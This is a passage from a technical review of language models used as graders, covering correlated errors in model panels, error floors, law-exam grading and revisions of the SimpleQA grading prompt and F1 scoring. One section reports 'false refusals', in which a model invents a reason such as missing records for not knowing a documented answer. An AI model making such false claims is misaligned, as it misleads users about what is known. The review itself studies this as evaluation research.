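Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

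Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature left the count between 2.15 and 2.18. Chain of thought lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### The shortfall against independent voting

To measure the effect of the shared mistakes, Kohli simulated a panel of the same nine models with independent votes. The simulation divided the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them. For each model and level, it estimated how often the model gave each label, given the correct label. It then drew the nine votes separately from these rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time.

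The table compares the simulation with the real panel. RewardBench is a preference task, in which a model picks the better of two responses.

| Task | Real panel | Best single model | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

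The real panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than independent voting would give on the three inference tasks, and 7 points lower on RewardBench. The best single model did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other three. Identifying the best model requires labelled data, and choosing it on the same items slightly overstates its accuracy, but its 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large to dismiss. For six of the nine members, removing that member alone would have raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have raised it most, by 1.3 points.

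The models were also sometimes unanimously wrong. All nine gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (90.9% accuracy). Models with these error rates would almost never all be wrong together if their errors were independent. Discarding the answers that graders disagree on would not remove errors like these.

Kohli then replaced the simple majority with weighted votes. Weighting each model by its accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI and none of it elsewhere. The models' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were too similar for four votes to outweigh five. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates without the correct labels, did best among the stable methods, closing 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI. A third scheme, which used the correlations to set the weights,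 closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the table suggests a narrower conclusion. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight on SNLI would have closed 46% of the gap, because that model was much more accurate than the majority. Someone with enough labels to identify a strong grader can gain more by using it alone than by adjusting the weights of a panel.

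### Disputed labels

These results come from sentence classification and a preference task, and none of the prompts contained a reference answer. Human annotators also disagreed unusually often about the inference items. At least 80% of them chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 28 of the 3,000 items across the three datasets had exact ties for the most common label.

Disputed labels raise the measured correlation, because all the models that choose the other defensible label are counted as wrong together. Suppose nine graders each judge 95% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes, but 5% of the human labels are wrong. Each grader will disagree with the labels on 9.5% of answers, and any two will both disagree with them on 4.75%. Their apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.45, and the formula gives the nine graders only 2.0 effective votes, even though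 their real mistakes are independent. Outdated references would have the same effect on factual graders that judge answers by the truth rather than by the reference.

There are signs of this in Kohli's data. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

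Disputed labels don't explain all of the models' correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where people largely agreed. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and applied the same formula, which gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The draws are independent for any given item, so any correlation between them comes from differences between items. That correlation is 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. Differences between items therefore account for perhaps a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

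### Three graders on short medical answers

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) includes a closer test of factual grading. The paper studies when to trust models that answer questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini graded the answers with the image, question and reference in its prompt. To check its grading, one author, who was not a medical expert, marked 200 short free-text answers without seeing GPT-5-mini's verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash then graded the same 200 answers.

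GPT-5-mini agreed with the human marks on 96.5% of the answers, Claude on 97.0% and Gemini on 92.0%. The majority vote of the three agreed on 97.5%, two answers more than GPT-5-mini and one more than Claude. The vote corrected five of GPT-5-mini's errors and introduced three new ones. If the vote were no better than GPT-5-mini, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 73% of the time. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say this result is not evidence that the vote is better.

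The published agreement rates also show how much the graders' errors overlapped. GPT-5-mini made 7 errors and Claude made 6, and they disagreed on 9 answers, so they must have shared 2 errors. The same calculation gives 1 shared error for GPT-5-mini and Gemini and 4 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two graders' errors is 0.24, which gives the three graders 2.0 effective votes. Independent graders with these error rates would have produced about one majority error in 200 answers, but this panel produced five.

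Claude and Gemini both erred mainly by accepting wrong answers, and the three new errors arose when they outvoted GPT-5-mini. The figures come from a handful of answers marked by one person. At least one of the shared errors, on an answer where all three graders disagreed with the human, could be the human's mistake.

Shared errors can also be rarer than this. In the tie-breaking experiments, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 70B shared about as many errors on TriviaQA as chance alone would produce. The number of effective votes depends on the graders and the questions, so the figure of two does not apply to all factual grading.

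### The error floor for correlated voters

When graders' errors are correlated, a panel's error rate falls only to a limit above zero as graders are added. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derive that limit in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* for equally accurate graders that choose between two verdicts.

Their model gives each grader a hidden score for each answer. The grader makes a mistake if the score falls below a threshold, which is set so that mistakes occur at the error rate *e*. The hidden score has two parts:

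hidden score = √*r* × (part shared by all graders) + √(1 − *r*) × (grader's own part)

Both parts are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so *r* is the correlation between any two graders' hidden scores. The shared part can represent anything that makes an answer hard for all the graders, such as an obscure alias.

With enough graders, their own parts average out and only the shared part matters. If it is low enough, more than half of the graders get the answer wrong, and adding more only makes that wrong majority more certain. The probability of this happening is the error floor:

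floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*r*)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For *e* = 10% and *r* = 0.4, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28. Dividing by √0.4 = 0.632 gives −2.03, and Φ(−2.03) is about 2.1%. The table shows how the error rate of a majority vote approaches this floor when each grader errs on 10% of answers.

| Number of graders | Majority error, independent | Majority error, hidden correlation 0.4 |
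|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.1% |

Panels of correlated graders can still help a good deal. In this example, three graders cut the error rate by about 40%, although three independent ones would have cut it by more than 70%. Under these assumptions, no rule for combining the votes can get below the floor, however it weights them.

In this formula, *r* is the correlation between graders' continuous hidden scores, whereas in the effective-votes formula it is the correlation between the yes-or-no errors that result from those scores. Two graders can have similar hidden scores and still land on opposite sides of the threshold, so their errors are less correlated than their scores. At a 10% error rate, a hidden correlation of 0.4 produces an error correlation of only about 0.19. An error correlation of 0.391 at the same error rate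 requires a hidden correlation of about 0.68, which puts the floor at 6%. Using 0.391 directly in the floor formula would give 2%, which is too low.

Kohli's MNLI figures provide a rough check. An average error rate of 32.5% and an error correlation of 0.391 imply a hidden correlation of about 0.59 and an error floor of about 28%. The real panel's error rate was 28.0%. Some of that match must be luck, because the task had three labels and the models were not equally accurate, but it suggests that adding more models of the same kind would have improved accuracy little.

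Turkmen and colleagues also estimated hidden correlations on factual questions. For each of 4,183 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, they asked 12 models "Is the answer X?" twice, once with the correct option and once with a wrong one. This is close to grading without a reference, because the models had to rely on their own knowledge to judge whether the answer was correct. The average hidden correlation was 0.55. Here, models from the same developer's family were more strongly correlated, typically at 0.7 to 0.8, than models from different families, at 0.4 to 0.5. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the correlations were about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 between them.

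They used these differences to choose panels. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose verdicts provide the most further information about the truth, given the verdicts already available. For MedMCQA it chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When verdicts were combined using a rule learned from labelled questions, five-model panels chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 17%, so adding four models removed less than one error per 100 verdicts. A simpler variant scored each model by how informative its verdicts were on their own, minus their overlap with the verdicts of models already chosen. It did worse because the overlap penalty led it to choose weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano.

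### Why repeated runs remove only noise

Self-consistency is more limited than a panel because every vote comes from the same model. Feng and colleagues divide a grader's error on an answer into a systematic part, which is the grader's average error over many runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging more runs shrinks the fluctuation but not the systematic part.

Suppose a grader accepts one correct answer in 90% of runs and another in only 30%. Averaging many runs gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so their systematic errors are 0.1 and 0.7. Self-consistency instead takes a majority vote, which makes the model's most frequent verdict on each answer more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. A vote of five runs accepts the first answer 99% of the time but the second only 16% of the time.

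Averaging grades reduces error only to the extent that the error is noise. Feng and colleagues ran three graders twice on 998 answers, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the reference list in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer's score changed by an average of only 0.016 to 0.021 between runs. After averaging both runs, the graders' mean error was still 0.112 to 0.116, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. More runs could have removed only a small part of this error.

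GPT-5-mini was less stable on the medical answers. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the same prompt, 11 of the 200 verdicts changed and agreement with the human marks fell from 96.5% to 93.0%. That seven-answer drop is larger than the two-answer gain from the three-model vote. Comparisons between a panel and a single grader should therefore include several runs of the single grader, since one unlucky run could make the panel look useful.

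A panel of different models can go further, because the others may outvote a systematic error that only one of them makes.

### Law exams, where pooling helped more

The strongest results in favour of panels come from much longer answers. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark German law exams on the usual scale from 0 to 18. The models marked 71 take-home answers in criminal law, averaging about 6,600 words, and 16 timed answers in public law, averaging about 1,500. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the gap between two marks.

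They tested two panels, one of three large open models and one of three smaller ones, and tried both the median and the minimum for combining each panel's marks. The table shows the better rule for each panel when the prompt included both a marking scheme and a sample solution.

| Panel and rule | Criminal law, panel | Criminal law, best member | Public law, panel | Public law, best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
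| Three large models, median | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| Three smaller models, minimum | 0.488 | 0.336 | 0.829 | 0.789 |

The gain of 0.15 for the smaller models in criminal law is far bigger than any gain Verga and colleagues found, but it depended on the rule for combining scores. With the median, the gain was only 0.03, and in public law the panel fell below its best member. With less information in the prompt, some panels gained nothing. GPT-5 alone scored 0.599 and 0.911, higher than either panel, though a university can run the open models without sending students' work to an outside company.

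Taking the minimum lowers marks, so it helps when graders are too generous. They often were in criminal law, where even the median of the three large models was at least two points too high on 54% of the answers. Much of the smaller panel's gain may therefore come from offsetting this generosity. For yes-or-no grading, taking the minimum means accepting an answer only if every grader accepts it, which reduces lenient errors but adds strict ones. On the medical answers, this rule would have repeated all six of GPT-5-mini's strict errors and so done worse than the majority vote, which made five errors in total.

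*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also takes the lowest score given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 when grading long answers to law exam questions. It reports that this consistently improved grading when compared with human experts, and that it limits the advantage a model gets from grading its own answers.

A panel of graders can help more with long exam answers than with short factual ones. One grader may miss a legal issue that another notices, and marks on a 19-step scale can err by different amounts in different directions, so combining them cancels some of the error. Graders have much less room to differ in these ways when they only judge whether a short answer names the right person. The human marks are also noisy. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, cite regrading studies in which the harshest and most generous marks for the same law exam answer differed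 by 6.5 points on average. The gains were measured on only 71 and 16 answers, so some may not hold up on a larger set.

### Thirty-two graders

If nine models have about two effective votes, a much larger panel should have hardly any more. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this with 32 models on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

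Li and colleagues also asked how many human annotators the panel could replace in estimating the distribution of people's labels. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third. As an estimate of that distribution, one randomly chosen person's label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the average of *m* people's labels has an expected squared error of 0.54/*m*. The panel is equivalent to the number of people whose average would have the same squared error as the panel's estimate. The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

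A third measure put the size of the same panels at 4.2 to 6.5 people. It counts the different directions in which the models deviate from the human labels but ignores how far they deviate, so a panel can score well on it and still be inaccurate. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which this kind of diversity rose by 14% while the squared error rose by 25%. Choosing graders only because they disagree with one another can therefore make a panel worse.

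Choosing the models for accuracy alone was not ideal either. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven models on four datasets, the fourth being 1,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. In all eight cases, some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate models. Swapping at most two members was enough to raise diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models made many of the same mistakes, so removing one did little harm.

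Finding such swaps requires human labels, and graders can replace only some of them. Kohli cites *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), which proves that when a grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias with human labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit may not apply to a factual grader with a reliable reference, because it can mark answers more accurately than the model under test can produce them.

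## The SimpleQA grading prompt and its revision

Many factuality benchmarks use a single grader with one long prompt, rather than a panel or a vote. The prompt is often adapted from the one OpenAI released in October 2024 with SimpleQA, its set of 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints that prompt in full. SimpleQA includes a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong.

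### Three grades instead of two

The grader receives the question, the reference and the candidate, and replies with a single letter for one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the candidate contains the whole reference and does not contradict it.
- *Incorrect*: the candidate contradicts the reference, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the candidate leaves out at least part of the reference but does not contradict it.

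All three definitions concern reference agreement, not factual correctness.

The third grade separates models that answer wrongly from models that decline to answer. In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o was also wrong more often, on 60.8% of the questions compared with Claude's 36.1%, because Claude declined to answer 35% and GPT-4o declined 1%.

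The prompt has fourteen few-shot examples, all answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. One answer labeled correct gives both names but adds that the speaker would have to double-check. The answer "Malia" alone is labeled incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and says the speaker doesn't know the other child is labeled not attempted. An answer that gives no names is labeled not attempted if it mentions two children and incorrect if it mentions three.

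Four rules follow the examples. A number must be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference, so for "120k" the grader should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. The candidate answer needs to include only what the question asks for, even if the reference contains more. It may leave out anything the question makes obvious, such as "California" after "San Francisco". The grader should overlook typing errors in people's names.

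One of OpenAI's examples contradicts the rule on numbers. It marks "1.75" correct for a height of 1.73 metres to show that the candidate can leave out the unit, but 1.75 is wrong under the rule. A grader that learns from the example might accept other near misses.

### How accurate the original grader was

Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with its grade on two. That is an error rate of 0.7%, but with a sample this size the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

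Another of their checks gives a rough idea of the strict rate. A third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 had been rejected by mistake. That is more than a quarter of the rejections, but the share is so high only because nearly all the answers were right. If the 944 accepted answers were all correct, the grader rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, a strict rate of 1.6%.

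Wei and colleagues report no similar reading of the 944 accepted answers, so the check doesn't measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers. It did find 28 questions with real faults, such as reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. They estimate from this that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, assuming the grader accepted no wrong answers.

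### Why other benchmarks copied it

The prompt is easy to reuse because it is plain text with three blanks to fill in, it requires no training, and a program can read the one-letter reply. OpenAI also published the code, and Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a page in a British government library of evaluations, describes an implementation based on it. Researchers who reuse the prompt can compare their results with published ones and probably feel less need to test the grader themselves.

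That last advantage is smaller than it seems, because OpenAI checked only one grader model on one set of answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites the agreement OpenAI found between its grader and humans to support using GPT-4o-mini as a grader. But the paper's version of the prompt leaves out all four rules, and its new human labels test only a second prompt, which detects refusals. With that second prompt, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a person on 84 of 100 answers, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements it labeled the answer a refusal when the person did not.

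### Grading each answer ten times

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) revised both the questions and the prompt in *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions whose sources gave irreconcilable answers.

Haas and colleagues then looked for answers that the grader marked inconsistently. Several models answered the questions, and the grader marked each answer ten times with OpenAI's prompt at a temperature of 2.0. A high temperature makes a model's less likely outputs more frequent. If a grader would normally choose "correct" with 95% probability and "incorrect" with 5%, a temperature of 2.0 changes the probabilities to about 81% and 19%, so ten runs will usually include at least one "incorrect". They read the answers whose grades varied most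 and found four recurring patterns.

One question asks who governed Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. The candidate answer correctly names Sri Prakasa but adds that he served until May 1950, which corrects the end date assumed in the question. The reference contains only the name, so this extra information does not contradict it, but a grader could still treat the disagreement with the question as a mistake.

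**Approximate numbers.** The reference answer for how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913 is 200. The candidate answer is three a minute, or 180 an hour. Under OpenAI's rule, this passes if only the 2 in "200" is significant, because 180 then rounds to 200, but fails if all three digits are significant.

Some responses claim that the information is missing. One model was asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. It replied that it could find no such player in the major databases and suggested that he might have played at a lower level. The reply gave no wrong name, but it cast doubt on whether a real player existed.

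**Soft refusals.** Another question is how long Burt worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*. The reference answer is seven years. The candidate answer is that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear that he had been there a very long time. This answer could count as a refusal or as a false statement about the show.

The first two patterns make it harder to choose between the grades "correct" and "incorrect", and the other two between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Haas and colleagues don't report how common each pattern was.

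The test also cannot find errors that the grader makes every time. If OpenAI's height example leads a grader to accept a wrong measurement in all ten runs, that grade is as consistent as a correct one. Some of the disagreement might also never arise in normal use, where graders usually run at a lower temperature. The test is good for finding ambiguous instructions, but it does not measure accuracy.

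### What Google changed

The largest change concerns numbers. Haas and colleagues deleted the rule on significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each reference that needed one. They sorted 201 questions as follows:

| Type of answer | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts and inherently exact values | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
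| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Excluded | 16 |

For example, the reference answer for the number of United Nations Volunteers serving in 2019 changed from "8,282" to "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". A candidate answer of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. The 1% margin would give Cannon's 200 stars a range of 198 to 202, which would make the candidate's answer in that case clearly incorrect.

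Rewriting the numeric references raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score (explained below) from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Gemini answered nearly every question, so the gain amounts to about 20 answers. Only 96 questions in the table have a margin. If they account for the whole gain, roughly one in five of them must have changed grade.

Some of the rejected answers clearly deserved to pass. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and a model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 too few. But the new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a guess that was off by 100,000 would also pass. A percentage margin cannot distinguish a model that remembers a slightly different official figure from one that guesses well.

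With a range in the reference answer, the grader only has to check whether a number falls within it, not decide how precise the answer should be. However, someone has to write a range for each numeric question. Researchers who copy the revised prompt but keep ordinary references will have no rule for grading approximate numbers.

The revision also tells the grader to judge only the direct answer and ignore anything beyond the reference, including corrections to the question, unless it contradicts the reference. The Assam answer now passes. An answer with the right name and a false date of birth would also pass, as long as the reference doesn't mention the date. OpenAI's prompt had allowed hedged answers only if they contained "no incorrect information", so Google's version puts more weight on agreement with the reference and less on factual correctness.

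Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats responses with several candidate answers. A response that mentions more than one possibility can now count as correct if it settles on the right one. If it never settles, it counts as not attempted. They therefore moved one of OpenAI's examples, which offers three different pairs of names for the Obama children, one of them right, from incorrect to not attempted. The change was meant to ensure that models never gain by listing guesses. But because F1 penalises a wrong answer more than a refusal, the new grade is milder than OpenAI's.

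Finally, they added more kinds of refusal to the not-attempted examples, including one in which the model claims it cannot find any information. This should resolve the case of the Colombian footballer. The changes lengthened the prompt from 963 words to 1,124, and the added length could itself affect whether a grader tends to be too lenient or too strict.

Haas and colleagues don't report comparing the revised prompt's grades with human labels or repeating the ten-grade test with it. Gemini's higher F1 is not evidence of better grading, since a grader that accepted every answer would raise the score much further. The case for the new prompt rests on its examples, most of which are convincing, rather than on a measured error rate.

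### The F1 score when a model can decline

F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions, so it lies closer to the lower one. *Overall correct* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and *correct given attempted* is the share of the questions it attempts that it answers correctly. This F1 measures the model under test, unlike the macro-F1 used earlier to assess graders.

With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* not attempted, the formula simplifies to:

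F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong and declines 200. Its "overall correct" score is 0.500 and its "correct given attempted" score is 500/800, or 0.625. Its F1 score is 1,000 / (1,000 + 600 + 200) = 0.556.

If a different grading prompt counts 50 of the refusals as incorrect, F1 falls to 1,000 / (1,000 + 700 + 150) = 0.541, even though the model's answers are the same. Each wrong answer adds two to the denominator and each refusal adds one, so every regraded refusal lowers the score a little.

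The same formula determines when a model should guess. Replacing a refusal with a guess adds one to the denominator and, if the guess is right, two to the numerator. The guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, which is about 28% in this example. This threshold is lowest for weak models and never exceeds 50%, consistent with Wei and colleagues' point that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

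They suggest an alternative score without this loophole. A correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns none and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The table compares three scores for the worked example, the last of which uses a penalty of one point.

| Score | Original grades | 50 refusals regraded as incorrect | Guessing pays above |
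|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (overall correct) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |
| F1 | 0.556 | 0.541 | 28% |
| Correct minus incorrect, as a share of all questions | 0.200 | 0.150 | 50% |

Whether the grader marks a response as a refusal or as incorrect does not affect accuracy, but it does affect accuracy on attempted questions and F1, especially for models that decline often. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 3.1% and answered 27.8% correctly. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 28.3 and 28.2. If the grader had counted 5% of each model's refusals as incorrect, Claude's F1 would have fallen to 27.7 and Gemini's would have stayed at 28.2.

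### Refusals that make false claims

Google's treatment of refusals is debatable. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean culture for *KoSimpleQA* and found that the grader chose "not attempted" too often. They added counter-examples to the prompt so that the grader would mark irrelevant answers, garbled text and *false refusals* as incorrect. In a false refusal, a model invents a reason for not knowing the answer, such as a lack of clear records.

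A model that denies that a documented fact exists has made a false claim that could mislead a user. The grader can recognise such a claim without looking anything up, since the reference shows that the answer is known. But the two prompts now conflict, because Google's examples treat "I cannot find any information" as a refusal, while Ko and colleagues count a response that claims no record exists as an error. The reply about the Colombian footballer could receive either grade.

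Ko and colleagues compared their prompt with human judgment. On answers from one Korean model, HCX SEED 14B in its reasoning mode, agreement with experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% with the "initial prompt" to 97.58% with theirs. They don't specify whether the initial prompt was OpenAI's or Google's. Part of the gain was to be expected if the experts counted false refusals as incorrect, because a prompt without that rule was bound to disagree with them. GPT-4 had similarly disagreed with annotators who were answering a slightly different question.

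### Prompts and graders in later benchmarks

Other benchmarks have added grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, adds a "partial" grade for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions to be answered from memory and adds an "unknown" grade for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the candidate answer matches the reference.

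| Source | Grades | Grader | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | A ChatGPT model | F1 |
| Haas and colleagues | The same three | GPT-4.1 | F1 |
| Ko and colleagues | The same three, with false refusals incorrect | GPT-4o | Accuracy and F1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Adds "partial" | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct minus incorrect |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Adds "unknown" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three runs averaged | Accuracy |

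Jackson and colleagues kept OpenAI's rule on significant figures, which makes their prompt contradict itself. It counts "100.2 million" as correct for a reference of "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partial for a reference of 28 million, because that answer gives more detail than the question requires. Partial answers get no credit, so this inconsistency can change a model's score. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with manual grading better than GPT-5 and two open models did, but they give no agreement rates. Repeating the evaluation ten times for a sample of models barely changed the scores, which again rules out noise but not systematic error.

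*The FACTS Leaderboard* similarly gives no figure for its grader's agreement with people on these questions, though it says the "unknown" grade improved an already accurate grader. Its one reported check replaced the three Gemini runs with one run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is some reassurance that the Gemini grader isn't favoring the Gemini models in the top two places, but all three graders could share an error.

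The choice of score can matter as much as the prompt. On the same FACTS questions, o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but GPT-5 had a higher F1 (59.7 to 57.6) because it declined to answer more often. Researchers still use both measures on SimpleQA Verified. *Thomson*, a model report from August 2026, uses F1. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Google's grading prompt but reports accuracy, which it considers easier to interpret.

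Epoch AI has also tried to eliminate refusals. According to its web page *SimpleQA Verified*, since 27 August 2026 it has told models that the task is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. With so few refusals, it hardly matters how the grader treats them, and F1 almost equals accuracy. With this prompt, the benchmark no longer measures whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for creating it. Jackson and colleagues instead tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

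Epoch AI retired its old scores when it changed the instruction, and changes to the grading prompt call for the same caution. Gemini gained 1.9 points from rewritten references, while only 0.4 points separated GPT-5 from o3 on the finished SimpleQA Verified. Some changes have no visible effect. GPT-4o scored 38.4 on the original questions both in OpenAI's paper and in Google's tests with GPT-4.1 as the grader. But GPT-4o rarely declines to answer, and the original references had no ranges, so two of the main sources of disagreement hardly arose. Readers can safely compare two published scores only if they know that both used the same questions, references, grading prompt, grader model and instructions about guessing. Otherwise, the saved answers have to be regraded with a single grader.

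## Sixty combinations of prompt, model and reasoning effort

Setting up a grader involves choosing a model, writing a prompt and, with recent models, deciding how much the model should reason before it answers. Researchers usually make these choices by intuition. Two studies, from 2024 and 2026, varied them systematically. The graders in the later study were much more accurate, but the direction of their errors still depended heavily on the set-up.

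### Thirteen graders on trivia questions

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared eleven language models and the two string-matching rules as graders. Nine models answered 400 TriviaQA questions, and each of the thirteen graders marked all the answers. The researchers chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it. Three annotators marked the same 1,200 answers, and their individual verdicts agreed with the majority verdict at an average Scott's pi of 0.96. The best grader, Llama-3 70B, reached 0.88. The real gap is probably a little smaller, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

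According to the researchers' summary, even the best graders' scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points. The full results contain two larger differences, both for the chat version of Llama-2 13B. People accepted 56.5% of its answers, while the graders Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B accepted 64% and 64.75%.

Scott's pi also doesn't show whether a grader's scores are too high or too low. GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.87, agreed with people almost exactly as well as Llama-3 70B. But averaged over the nine models, Llama's scores were 2.7 points too high and GPT-4 Turbo's were 1.2 points too low.

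Thakur and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from Llama-2 7B by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 97%. But they rejected only 34% and 23%, respectively, of the answers that gave part of the required information. In the example of a partial answer, the question is about the five Tudor monarchs and the candidate writes "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I".

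Some of this gap comes from the instructions. The annotators had a written rule to reject underspecified answers, but the standard grading prompt asked only whether the response was correct, based on the references. Without that rule, a grader might reasonably accept an underspecified answer such as "Edward".

Two longer prompts did include the rule. The 245-token prompt told the grader to accept an answer only if it contained all the information in a reference, and to count it as no match if the comparison required world knowledge. The 301-token prompt copied the annotators' guidelines and examples. Only the three strongest graders improved with the extra detail. Thakur and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have been unable to follow so many instructions at once. The longest prompt also contradicts itself, because it tells the grader to answer with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect",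 and then allows "maybe correct" in doubtful cases.

The weaker graders sometimes failed on answers identical to a reference. For a question about Aberdeen's nickname, the candidate "Granite City" was in the reference list, but Llama-2 7B accepted it with the list in one order and rejected it in another. Some graders also accepted "Sure" as an answer. Thakur and colleagues think that when the candidate has nothing to do with the question, a grader may evaluate one of the references instead.

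### Ten newer models on much harder questions

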